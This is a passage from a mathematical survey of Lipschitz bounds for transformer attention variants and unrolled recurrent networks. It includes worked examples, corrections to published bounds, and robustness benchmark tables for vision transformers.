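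The full bound is smaller than the one by Castin and colleagues for some inputs and larger for others. Take $n=100$, $\kappa=1$ and $\|W_V\|_2=1$ again. If all weights are equal, then $\|P\|_2=1$ and the full bound is at most 3, compared with their 39. But $\|X\|_2^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$, and a single token with its weight split between two others is enough to raise the maximum to 1/2. The full bound can then reach $10+100=110$. In the worst case it grows linearly with $n$.

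On 5,000 ImageNet images in ViT-L, with 196 tokens per image, the new bound was the tightest across the heads and layers. The most recent model the paper covers is Qwen3-VL-4B, whose vision encoder has 24 blocks with 16 heads each. On 100 images of 1,500 tokens, the new bound was again below the older ones. The true norm required too much computation at that size, so we don't know how loose the new bound is there.

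The paper also gives a bound that doesn't use the computed weights, $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n\,(1+2\kappa)$, and presents it as a constant-factor improvement on Castin and colleagues. In the example with 100 tokens, this bound is 30 for $\kappa=1$ and 210 for $\kappa=10$. These values are smaller than those from the theorem as stated (39 and 347) but larger than those from the version with $n+1$ (25 and 175).

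A certificate that uses this bound would also need a limit on how far the attention weights can shift within the certified ball. This is delicate because the bound takes a maximum over $i$, so a single token whose attention becomes evenly split raises the bound for the whole layer.

### Penalizing evenly split attention

The same formula suggests a way to make a network less sensitive during training. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* proposes JaSMin, a regularizer that sums the logarithm of the softmax estimate over all heads and layers, using the token with the largest estimate in each head. This pushes the attention weights toward one of two extremes. For instance, if the estimate is at most 0.09, the largest weight must be either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A second variant divides the estimate for the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian by the estimate for the $k$-th largest,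 which favours attention spread evenly over at least $k$ tokens.

The paper tests both variants by fine-tuning a medium-sized vision transformer and compares them with Specformer, which penalizes the norms of the query, key and value matrices. The networks were attacked with PGD and AutoAttack, which search for damaging changes to an image. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, with the largest allowed change per pixel value. Imagenette is a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

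| Data and training | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 91.1 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Specformer | 90.1 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, first variant | 88.8 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, $k=10$ | 91.1 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Imagenette, baseline | 98.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Imagenette, Specformer | 98.1 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, $k=30$ | 97.1 | 20.7 | 10.6 |

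On CIFAR-100, JaSMin also clearly lowered the Jacobian norm of the whole network (excluding the tokenization layer) at the test images, while Specformer hardly changed its mean. So the attention weights influence the network's sensitivity. The effect is modest as a defence, since even the best CIFAR-100 network misclassified more than 96% of the images under AutoAttack. The attacks ran for only 4 to 10 steps, so stronger ones might do more damage, and none of these figures are certificates.

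A strong penalty could also hinder training by shrinking the gradients for the query and key matrices, because these gradients contain the same softmax Jacobian. The paper reports no vanishing gradients at the setting it tested with $k=10$, but a penalty a hundred times stronger changed the gradients markedly and gave poor accuracy. The variant with $k$ also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because under a causal mask the first $k-1$ tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

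### The worst-token norm

Emadi works in the worst-token norm, where the length factor disappears. For a single head, and with $\|A\|_2$ in place of the separate norms of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the bound at a given input is

$$\|W_V\|_2\,(1+2\,\theta\,\kappa),$$

where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the attention weights. Setting $\theta=1$ gives a bound for the whole ball, which is 3 for $\kappa=1$ and 21 for $\kappa=10$, at any length and with or without a mask.

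To derive the bound, suppose that no token moves by more than $\delta$. With fixed weights, an average moves no further than the value that moved most, which accounts for the 1 in the bound. The weights also change. Each score depends on two tokens, so it changes by at most $2\|A\|_2R\,\delta$. After softmax, the weights change in total by at most $\theta$ times this amount, and they multiply values of length at most $\|W_V\|_2R$.

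Attention is still just as sensitive to long inputs, but the worst-token norm measures only the largest change in any one token. If every token attends only to the first, for example, a change in that token reaches all $n$ outputs, and the norm counts it only once.

Converting the bound for the whole ball to the Frobenius norm multiplies it by the usual factor of $\sqrt n$. The result, $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n\,(1+2\kappa)$, is the same as the Frobenius bound from *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*.

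If every layer of a deep network has a worst-token bound, one can multiply these bounds and convert only the product to a Frobenius bound. The factor of $\sqrt n$ then enters once instead of in every attention layer. If the classifier reads its scores from a single token, the conversion adds no factor, because a single vector has the same size in both norms and the worst-token size of an input change is never larger than its Frobenius norm.

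### How evenly the weights can be split

The number $\theta$ comes from an exact formula for softmax. Emadi measures the change of the scores by its largest entry, and the change of the weights by the sum of absolute values, which is twice the weight that moves from some tokens to others. For weights $p$, the norm of the softmax Jacobian between these two measures is

$$\theta(p)=4\max_S\,p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big),$$

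where $S$ runs over all sets of tokens and $p(S)$ is their combined weight.

The worst change of the scores raises some of them by the full amount and lowers the others by the same amount, because a convex function on a cube is largest at a corner. Let $S$ be the set of raised scores and $p(S)$ its total weight. Per unit change in the scores, the Jacobian increases each weight in $S$ by $2p_i(1-p(S))$ and decreases each of the others by $2p_i\,p(S)$. The absolute changes add up to $4p(S)(1-p(S))$, which is largest when $p(S)$ is as close as possible to one half.

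So $\theta$ depends on how evenly the weights can be divided into two groups. The weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give $\theta=1$ even though they are far from uniform, because they can be divided into two groups that each sum to 1/2. If one token has at least half the weight, the best split puts that token alone in one group, and $\theta=4p_{\max}(1-p_{\max})$, which is 0.36 when the largest weight is 0.9. In general $\theta\ge1-p_{\max}^2$, so $\theta$ is above 0.9 when the largest weight is 0.3.

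For evenly spread attention, this result differs sharply from the previous bound because the two again measure changes in the scores differently. With 100 equal weights, the Euclidean norm of the softmax Jacobian is only 0.01, while $\theta$ is 1. If all 100 scores change by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1, but the Euclidean norm of the change is 1. Spreading attention evenly therefore helps when the Euclidean norm of the score change is limited, but does not help when every score may change a little.

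Emadi tracked $\theta$ while training language models with 774 million parameters, 36 layers and a context of 1,024 tokens. Finding the best split exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so Emadi sorted the weights, added them up from the largest down, and stopped where the sum was closest to one half. This gives a lower bound on $\theta$. Each measurement covered 512 sampled sets of attention weights from each of three layers.

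In three runs with normalization at the start of each residual branch, attention became much more concentrated, with the average largest weight rising from 0.010 to 0.174. Yet the median lower bound on $\theta$ was at least 0.995 in every sampled layer, so at least half of the sampled tokens stayed almost as sensitive as softmax allows. A minority became less sensitive. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the bound was between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run, and the tokens below it had largest weights approaching 0.9.

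These runs stopped after 2,000 updates and 131 million tokens, which is very early in training, and a finished model may have more tokens with one dominant weight. That would hardly improve the bound unless every token in a head had a dominant weight, because the bound uses the largest $\theta$ among all tokens of the head. Otherwise, the bound is at best about $\|W_V\|_2(1+2\kappa)$. Emadi pooled the heads when sampling, so the data show a $\theta$ near 1 for at least one head in each sampled layer, but don't establish this for every head.

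## Attention layers built to be Lipschitz

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because a token can give equal weight to other tokens that are very far apart. Bounding the tokens makes the constant finite, but it then depends on their size. Changing how the layer computes its weights can instead give one bound that holds for every sequence. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot products with squared distances, and later designs rescale or normalize the scores. All of these designs depend on conditions that are easy to omit in an implementation.

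### L2 attention and its two conditions

L2 attention sets the weights to

$$P_{ij}\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d/H}}\Big).$$

Expanding the square gives a term $\|W_Qx_i\|^2$ that is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score is twice the usual inner product minus $\|W_Kx_j\|^2$, which makes L2 attention equivalent to dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys. In a five-layer model, L2 attention was about as fast as dot-product attention, taking 108 seconds for one pass over the training data compared with 110.

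The formula alone doesn't make the layer Lipschitz. Kim and colleagues also require $W_Q=W_K$ in every head, and they multiply the average by an extra matrix before the value matrix:

$$f_i(X)=W_VA\sum_jP_{ij}x_j,\qquad A=\frac{W_Q^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d/H}} .$$

The layer may not be Lipschitz when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ. An example is the sequence $(s,0)$ of one-entry tokens, with $W_Q=1$ and $W_K=2$. The first token's query is $s$ and the keys are $2s$ and 0. Both keys are at distance $s$ from the query, so both tokens get weight 1/2 for any $s$. The derivative of the averaged first output with respect to the second token is $\tfrac12-s^2$, which is about −10,000 for $s=100$. Kim and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs whenever $W_K$ has full rank and differs from $W_Q$. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues write the score with two separate matrices and call it Lipschitz, which is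 true only if the matrices are equal.

The extra matrix $A$ is needed because a head is usually narrower than a token, so its distances don't depend on some directions. Let $W_Q=W_K=(1,0)$, and take the tokens $(0,0)$ and $(1,s)$. The distance depends only on the first entries, and the second token has a weight of 0.27 in the first token's average. A small change in the first entry of the first token changes this weight at a rate of 0.39, so the second entry of the average changes at a rate of $0.39\,s$. Multiplying by $A$ removes that entry from the output.

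Kim and colleagues see little harm in the extra matrix, since $W_V$ transforms the result anyway. But $A$ has rank at most $d/H$, so a head can pass on only the part of a token that it also uses for matching. Because the query and key matrices are equal, each token is also at distance zero from itself, so it always gives itself the largest weight, and no other token can receive more than half.

### Why distant tokens lose their influence

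Let $B=W_Q/(d/H)^{1/4}$ and $y_j=Bx_j$, so that $A=B^\top B$ and $P_{ij}\propto e^{-\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$. Write $m_i=\sum_jP_{ij}y_j$ for the average and $C_i$ for the covariance of the $y_j$ under the weights of token $i$. If the $y_j$ change by small vectors $\eta_j$, the average changes by

$$2C_i\eta_i+2\sum_jP_{ij}(y_j-m_i)(y_i-y_j)^\top\eta_j+\sum_jP_{ij}\eta_j .$$

As with dot-product attention, the danger lies in the variance. Here, however, both the norm of $C_i$ and the coefficients in the second term are at most

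$$D_i=\sum_jP_{ij}\|y_j-y_i\|^2=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}z_j^2e^{-z_j^2}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-z_j^2}},\qquad z_j=\|y_j-y_i\| .$$

As a token moves away, its weight shrinks much faster than its squared distance grows, so the product $z^2e^{-z^2}$ tends to zero. The 1 in the denominator comes from the attending token's zero distance to itself, and it keeps normalization from scaling the other weights back up. This 1 is missing when $W_Q\neq W_K$.

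To find the largest possible value $D$, set the derivatives to zero. At the maximum, all the other tokens lie at the same squared distance $1+D$. Substituting this gives

$$D\,e^{D+1}=n-1 .$$

With $\phi(t)=te^{t+1}$, the solution is $D=\phi^{-1}(n-1)$, which grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. For $n=1{,}024$, $D$ is about 4.44. This value occurs when the other 1,023 tokens all lie at squared distance 5.44 and together receive 82% of the weight.

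This layer's derivative stays bounded on the sequence $(0,s,-s)$ as $s$ grows, whereas that of dot-product attention does not. The table shows the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token, with all weight matrices equal to 1.

| $s$ | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

The proof also covers masked attention if every token can still attend to itself. One can then replace $n$ with the largest number of tokens that any token can attend to.

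### The bounds in different norms

The coefficients in the formula for the change of the average add up to at most $4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1$. In the worst-token norm, one head therefore has the bound

$$\frac{\|W_Q\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d/H}}\,\big(4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1\big)\,\|W_V\|_2\|W_O\|_2 .$$

For the Frobenius norm, Kim and colleagues bound each output separately and combine the $n$ results, which multiplies this by $\sqrt n$. With 1,024 tokens, one head of width 64 and all weight norms equal to 1, the Frobenius bound is

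$$\frac{32}{8}\,(4\times4.44+1)\approx75,$$

and the worst-token bound is about 2.3. Part of the 75 is avoidable. The term $2C_i\eta_i$ affects only the output of token $i$, so it doesn't need the factor $\sqrt n$. Treating it separately lowers the bound to about 41. For several heads, one takes the root of the sum of the squared bounds and applies $\|W_O\|_2$ once.

For one head, the published Euclidean theorem mistakenly has $\|W_Q\|_2$ where the derivation gives $\|W_Q\|_2^2$. For example, with two tokens of one entry each, $W_Q=10$ and $W_V=W_O=1$, moving both tokens by $\delta$ leaves their distance unchanged and moves both outputs by $100\,\delta$, but the printed formula gives a bound of about 30. The formula is still a valid bound when $\|W_Q\|_2\le1$.

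The bound in the maximum norm, which measures changes by their largest single entry, doesn't have this problem:

$$r_Q\,r_V\,r_O\,\Big(4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+\frac1{\sqrt{d/H}}\Big).$$

Here $r_V$ and $r_O$ are the largest absolute row sums of $W_V$ and $W_O$, and $r_Q$ is the product of the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum of $W_Q$. With several heads, $r_Q$ and $r_V$ are the largest values over all heads. If all three numbers are 1 and the heads have width 64, the bound rises from 18 at 1,024 tokens to only 42 at a million. Under the corresponding assumption on spectral norms, the Euclidean bound rises from 75 to about 5,400 over the same range. For the norm that sums the absolute values of all entries, Kim and colleagues cite *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), whose bound grows like $\sqrt{d\log n}$.

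### How tight the bounds are

Kim and colleagues searched for the inputs at which an attention layer is steepest, using one head, tokens with one entry and all weights equal to 1. For each sequence length $n$ they tested between 100 and 1,000, they maximized the norm of the Jacobian from 50 random starting points. In the maximum norm, the steepest slope they found grew with $\log n$ at nearly the same rate as the upper bound. This suggests that the bound grows at the right rate, although a gap remained between the bound and the slopes they found, which may come from the bound's constant factor or from an imperfect search.

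In the Euclidean norm, the slopes Kim and colleagues found also seemed to grow only like $\log n$, far more slowly than the bound's $\sqrt n\log n$. Either the search missed the steepest inputs or the factor $\sqrt n$ is unnecessary, at least for tokens with one entry. Kim and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

### Invertible attention and language models

Dividing an attention branch by slightly more than its Lipschitz bound makes it a contraction, so the residual block becomes invertible. In the inversion test that dot-product attention failed, L2 attention recovered its inputs once the scaling factor was small enough.

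Kim and colleagues then compared three kinds of transformer on predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. They used eight heads, width 512 and a fixed learning rate. The "contractive" version divides L2 attention by its maximum-norm bound. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on the test set, where lower is better.

| Layers | Dot-product | L2, equal matrices | L2, contractive |
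|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dot-product attention did better in shallow models but did not train beyond 10 layers. L2 attention trained at every depth and had the best result overall, 1.008 at 12 layers. The contractive version needed 16 layers to come close, because dividing by the bound leaves little of the attention output. For the longest sequences, of 288 characters, the bound is about 14 times the product of the weight norms.

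The fixed learning rate affects this comparison. With a tuned schedule, dot-product attention and L2 attention with separate matrices performed about equally well, and making the matrices equal reduced performance slightly. Doubling the width of the shared matrix to restore the number of parameters did not help, so the restriction itself seems to cause the drop.

*Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention* (Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri, 2021) used the layer in invertible generative models of images. Adding it to an invertible ResNet lowered the bits per dimension from 1.05 to 0.87 on MNIST and from 3.45 to 3.40 on CIFAR-10. In a stronger model, Residual Flow, it improved the result on MNIST (0.97 to 0.90) but worsened it on CIFAR-10 (3.28 to 3.34).

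The guarantee behind these models is weaker than it looks. Mukherjee and colleagues divide by the Euclidean bound that is missing a square. They also compute $x+\gamma f(x)$ inside the residual branch, where $f$ is the divided attention layer and $\gamma$ is a trained number. The Lipschitz constant of this step can be up to $1+|\gamma|$, so the whole branch is a contraction only if the convolutions around it compensate.

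### Rescaling the scores

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, keep the inner products and divide them by a number that depends on the whole sequence. For transformers, the score is

$$\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\max\{uv,\,uw,\,vw\}},$$

where $u$ is the Frobenius norm of all queries together, $v$ is the length of the longest key, and $w$ is the length of the longest value.

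The product $uv$ keeps every score between −1 and 1. The products with $w$ cover the case where the queries and keys are tiny but the values are huge. Without them, a tiny change in a query could shift the weights substantially, and the values would turn that shift into a huge change in the output. The denominator also changes with the input, so the proof needs a separate condition that it changes slowly enough.

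One head, as a function of its queries, keys and values, then has a Lipschitz bound of $e^{\sqrt3}+2\sqrt6\approx10.6$ in the Frobenius norm, for sequences of any length and tokens of any size. The head needs neither equal matrices nor an extra matrix.

The drawback is that attention flattens as the sequence gets longer. If all $n$ queries have the same length, each is $1/\sqrt n$ as long as $u$, so no score can exceed $1/\sqrt n$ in absolute value. For 1,024 tokens that limit is 1/32, and a token's largest attention weight is at most 6.5% above its smallest, so the layer computes almost a plain average.

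This matters less in graph attention networks, where each node averages over its neighbours, usually only a few. The version for these networks also uses a simpler denominator, because the query is a trained parameter and not an input. In a 20-layer network, gradients grew to about $10^8$ during training without rescaling but stayed stable with it. On Cora, a citation network where the task is to classify papers by topic, a 30-layer network reached 63.5% accuracy with residual connections, 69.3% with rescaling alone and 29.5% with neither. These experiments support the method for deep graph networks but provide little evidence about long text.

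In the image models of Mukherjee and colleagues, rescaled attention improved Residual Flow on CIFAR-10 from 3.28 to 3.05 bits per dimension but worsened it on MNIST from 0.97 to 1.14.

### Cosine similarity

LipsFormer, the vision transformer that centers tokens without dividing by their standard deviation, also changes attention. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, normalize every query, key and value:

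$$q_i=\frac{W_Qx_i}{\sqrt{\|W_Qx_i\|^2+\epsilon}},$$

and likewise for $k_i$ and $v_i$. The score is $\tau\,q_i^\top k_j$, which is essentially the cosine of the angle between query and key times a number $\tau$. A second number $\nu$ multiplies the output. The query and key matrices can differ.

Their Euclidean bound is

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(n(n-1)\tau\|W_K\|_2+(n-1)\tau\|W_Q\|_2+n\|W_V\|_2\Big).$$

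With $n=1{,}024$, $\epsilon=0.00001$ and everything else equal to 1, this is about 660 million. Nair halves the terms with $\tau$ by using the Lipschitz constant 1/2 for softmax, which still leaves about 330 million.

The growth with $n^2$ comes from the proof, not from the layer. The normalized vectors have length at most 1, so the three-part argument for dot-product attention on bounded inputs applies directly. Each normalization contributes a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, and the result is

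$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(\tau\|W_Q\|_2+\sqrt c\,\big(\tau\|W_K\|_2+\|W_V\|_2\big)\Big),$$

where $c$, the total attention that one token can receive, is at most $n$ and at most $e^{2\tau}$. For the same numbers, this bound is about 2,000, and it stays there for longer sequences.

The remaining size comes almost entirely from $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0$ the layer is no longer Lipschitz, because a vector's direction reverses abruptly as it passes through zero. For example, suppose there are two one-entry tokens, $t$ and 1, and that $\tau$, $\nu$ and all weights are 1. For any positive $t$, both normalized values are 1, and so is the first output. For any negative $t$, the first output is about −0.76. Changing $t$ from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore moves the output by about 1.76, and so does any smaller step across zero. Large tokens can cause the same jump, because a head narrower than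 the token always maps some nonzero tokens to a zero query. Qi and colleagues introduce $\epsilon$ so that the cosine is defined for zero vectors, but it also sets the scale of the whole bound.

The choice of $\tau$ also involves a trade-off. A token can give half its attention weight to one of 1,024 tokens only if $\tau$ is at least about 3.5. But all 1,024 tokens can then give half their weight to the same token, so $c$ can reach 512, and the bound rises from 2,000 to about 33,000.

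### Normalizing only queries and keys

Many transformers normalize the queries and keys but not the values, usually to keep the scores from growing during training. This is not enough for a global Lipschitz bound, because the layer still multiplies the attention weights by values of any size, even though the weights themselves change at a limited rate.

Return to the tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$ with weights of 1, normalized in the same way as in LipsFormer, with $\tau=1$. The query of the first token has slope $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ at zero, and the other two keys are close to 1 and −1. The first output therefore changes at a rate of about

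$$\frac{2s}{3\sqrt\epsilon} .$$

This grows with $s$ instead of $s^2$, but for $\epsilon=0.00001$ and $s=100$ it is about 21,000, three times the value for ordinary dot-product attention. So query-key normalization can make the worst case steeper at ordinary token sizes, even though it limits the scores.

The values are bounded if a normalization layer precedes the attention, as in most current language models. The two layers together are then Lipschitz on all sequences, but a product bound contains two factors of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, one for each normalization.

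### Dividing by the width

Another approach assumes that queries, keys and values are already small and chooses the scaling to match. Measure a token of width $d$ by its length divided by $\sqrt d$. Two vectors of size 1 in this sense can have an inner product of up to $d$. The usual division by $\sqrt d$ allows scores of up to $\sqrt d$, while dividing by $d$ keeps them between −1 and 1. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) uses this scaling. (With several heads, $d$ here is the width of one head.)

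Newhouse and colleagues prove the bound in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025). If we add up the worst-token changes of the queries, keys and values, the output changes by at most

$$\max\big(1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)$$

times that sum, where $\|q\|$, $\|k\|$ and $\|v\|$ are the sizes of the largest query, key and value. For sizes of at most 1 the bound is 1, at any sequence length. The reason is the same as for the worst-token bound of ordinary attention: the total change of a token's weights is at most the largest change of its scores. Since queries, keys and values all depend on the same input, their changes add up to as much as three times the input change when each map has a constant of 1. The layer therefore multiplies its output by 1/3.

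With the usual scaling, the scores change $\sqrt d$ times faster, so the bound before this division would be 8 for heads of width 64 and inputs of size 1.

The formula does not enforce the size condition. If the values grow to size 10 while the queries and keys stay at size 1, the bound grows to 10. A certificate therefore has to track token size from layer to layer or enforce a limit on it. The small scores also limit how sharply a token can attend. With 1,024 tokens and scores between −1 and 1, no attention weight can exceed about 0.7%. Larger queries and keys allow sharper attention but also increase the bound.

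### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention as a gradient step, much like the convex potential layer for convolutional networks. A simple case shows the idea. For fixed keys, the average $\sum_jP_jk_j$ with weights $P_j\propto e^{x^\top k_j}$ is the gradient of the convex function $\log\sum_je^{x^\top k_j}$, and its Jacobian is the covariance of the keys. If the keys have length at most $R$, this Jacobian has eigenvalues between 0 and $R^2$. The map

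$$x-\eta\sum_jP_jk_j$$

therefore has constant at most 1 for every step size $\eta$ between 0 and $2/R^2$. In the 2026 paper, too, the admissible step size depends on the set that contains the inputs. The constant of 1 applies to one token while the distribution of the other tokens stays fixed. When that distribution changes, the paper guarantees only some finite constant that depends on the input set, so the map on whole sequences need not have constant 1.

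*Riemann GeoResolver* (2026) uses distance-based weights, as L2 attention does, but its guarantee is weaker. Its bound requires bounded inputs and grows like $n/\epsilon^2$ in general. The advertised growth with $\log n$ also requires the keys to form a few clusters or lie close to a few directions. The proof considers only how an output changes with its own query, so it does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the layer as a map between sequences.

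The third approach removes attention's input-dependent weights. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention in a vision transformer with a shift, which moves some channels of the image to neighbouring positions. The shift has no parameters, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. LipNeXt, which Brau and colleagues describe, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts them, and applies $R^\top$. If the shift only reorders entries, all three steps preserve distances, so the layer's constant is exactly 1. With shifts, information travels only a short way per layer, as in a stack of small convolutions, and the positions each output draws on do not depend on the input.

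The table lists the conditions for fixed weights. Growth with $n$ refers to the upper bound, which may grow faster than the true constant.

| Mechanism | Where the bound holds | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 attention with $W_Q=W_K$ and the matrix $A$ | all sequences | $\sqrt n\log n$ (Frobenius), $\log n$ (worst-token or maximum norm) |
| Rescaled scores | all sequences | none (Frobenius) |
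| Cosine similarity, $\epsilon>0$ | all sequences | $n^2$ as published; none for fixed $\tau$ with the three-part argument (Frobenius) |
| Query-key normalization, $\epsilon>0$ | sequences with bounded values | none (worst-token) |
| Scores divided by $d$ | queries, keys and values of size at most 1 | none (worst-token) |
| Gradient step | a bounded set, with the other tokens fixed | none (one token) |
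| *Riemann GeoResolver* | bounded inputs, changes of the query only | $n$, or $\log n$ for clustered keys |
| Shift | all sequences | none (Frobenius) |

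## Recurrent networks unrolled through time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one input at a time and stores what it has read in a state vector. The simplest version starts from a fixed state $h_0$ and computes

$$h_t=\varphi(Uh_{t-1}+Wx_t+b)$$

with the same matrices at every step. Writing out all $T$ steps, which is called unrolling, gives an ordinary network of $T$ layers with shared weights. Each layer also receives a fresh input $x_t$, and this changes how the layer bounds combine.

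### Two geometric sums

Suppose the activation $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant 1, like tanh or ReLU, and let $\lambda=\|U\|_2$. If the inputs change by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$, the change $e_t$ of the state satisfies $\|e_t\|\le\lambda\|e_{t-1}\|+\|W\|_2\|\delta_t\|$. Applying this $T$ times gives

$$\|e_T\|\le\|W\|_2\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k\,\|\delta_{T-k}\| .$$

A change of the input $k$ steps before the end therefore reaches the final state with a factor of at most $\|W\|_2\lambda^k$.

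If every input may move by the same amount, the worst-token norm is the right measure, and the bound is a geometric sum. If we measure the whole sequence in the Frobenius norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the root of a sum of squares. For $\lambda\ne1$ the two bounds are

$$\|W\|_2\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|W\|_2\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda^{2T}}{1-\lambda^2}} .$$

The table shows them for $\|W\|_2=1$ and $T=100$.

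| $\lambda$ | Worst-token bound | Frobenius bound | Factor for an input 50 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 6.6 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 138,000 | 30,000 | 117 |

Multiplying layer constants gives a much looser bound. One can treat each step as a layer that takes in the state and all the remaining inputs, and outputs the new state and the later inputs. For $\lambda=0.9$ that layer has the bound $\sqrt{0.9^2+1}\approx1.35$, and the product over 100 steps is 7.7 trillion instead of 2.3. The path-sum rule for graphs gives 10, because it does not account for each input entering only once.

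Both sums are exact for a network with a single tanh unit at the all-zero sequence, where every slope of tanh is 1. With $\lambda=1.1$, the final state there changes 138,000 times as fast as the inputs. This rate can only hold for tiny changes, because tanh keeps the state between −1 and 1. The state therefore can't change by more than 2, and this limit is tighter than the Lipschitz bound once the inputs move by more than about 0.000015.

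Some applications use the state at every step, not just the last. The norm of the state change at each step is at most the sum over $k \ge 0$ of $\|W\|_2\lambda^k$ times the norm of the input change $k$ steps earlier. Shifting the sequence of input changes in time does not increase its Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius bound from the input sequence to the state sequence is $\|W\|_2/(1-\lambda)$ when $\lambda<1$.

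### Contraction and memory

For $\lambda<1$, the two sums stay below $\|W\|_2/(1-\lambda)$ and $\|W\|_2/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ for every $T$, so each bound covers sequences of any length. In this case the state update is a contraction, so two different states that receive the same input move closer together.

The price is that the network forgets. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, compare the full network with one that starts from a zero state and reads only the last $k$ inputs. If the inputs have length at most $B$ and a zero state with zero input stays at zero, the two final states differ by at most

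$$\frac{\lambda^k\,\|W\|_2\,B}{1-\lambda} .$$

With $\|W\|_2B=1$, the last 66 inputs determine the state to within 0.01 when $\lambda=0.9$, and the last 917 do when $\lambda=0.99$. A contracting recurrent network is therefore close to a feed-forward network with a finite window, and a task that depends on older inputs needs $\lambda$ near or above 1.

The condition $\|U\|_2<1$ is sufficient for a length-independent bound but not necessary. Let

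$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has norm 2.12, so the geometric sum exceeds $10^{32}$ at $T=100$. Now count changes of the second entry ten times as heavily as changes of the first. In this weighted norm, $U$ has norm 0.61. An activation that acts on each entry separately still has constant 1, so the update contracts. Converting back costs a factor of at most 10, which leaves the bound $10\,\|W\|_2/0.39\approx26\,\|W\|_2$ for every $T$.

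### Gated units

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second vector $c_t$, the cell state, and updates it through gates:

$$c_t=i_t\circ z_t+f_t\circ c_{t-1},\qquad h_t=o_t\circ\tanh(c_t).$$

The input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are sigmoids of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and $z_t$ is a tanh of the same two vectors. Each has its own recurrent matrix, $U_i$, $U_f$, $U_o$ and $U_z$.

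The term $f_t\circ c_{t-1}$ multiplies two functions of the state, and, as with attention, this product has no global Lipschitz constant. In a one-unit LSTM with $U_f=1$, $h_{t-1}=0$ and zero input, the forget gate has its maximum slope, 1/4. A small change in $h_{t-1}$ then changes $c_t$ through the forget gate by about 25 times as much when the cell state $c_{t-1}$ is 100, and by about 250 times as much when it is 1,000.

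However, an LSTM with bounded inputs can't reach arbitrary cell states. The entries of $h$ lie between −1 and 1, so the argument of the forget gate has some upper limit $a$, and the gate never exceeds $F=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Since $|c_t|\le1+F|c_{t-1}|$, a cell that starts at zero stays below

$$\frac1{1-F}=1+e^a .$$

This is 8.4 for $a=2$ and 149 for $a=5$, so the bound is finite but can be large.

On these reachable states, Miller and Hardt give conditions under which the step contracts. Let $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ be the largest absolute row sum of a matrix. They require

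$$\|U_i\|_\infty,\ \|U_o\|_\infty<1-F,\qquad\|U_z\|_\infty\le\frac{1-F}4,\qquad\|U_f\|_\infty<(1-F)^2 .$$

To see why, measure changes by their largest entry and write $\Delta$ for the change of a vector. Sigmoid has constant 1/4 and tanh has constant 1, so the product rule gives

$$\|\Delta c_t\|\le\Big(\frac{\|U_i\|_\infty+\|c_{t-1}\|\,\|U_f\|_\infty}4+\|U_z\|_\infty\Big)\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|+F\,\|\Delta c_{t-1}\| .$$

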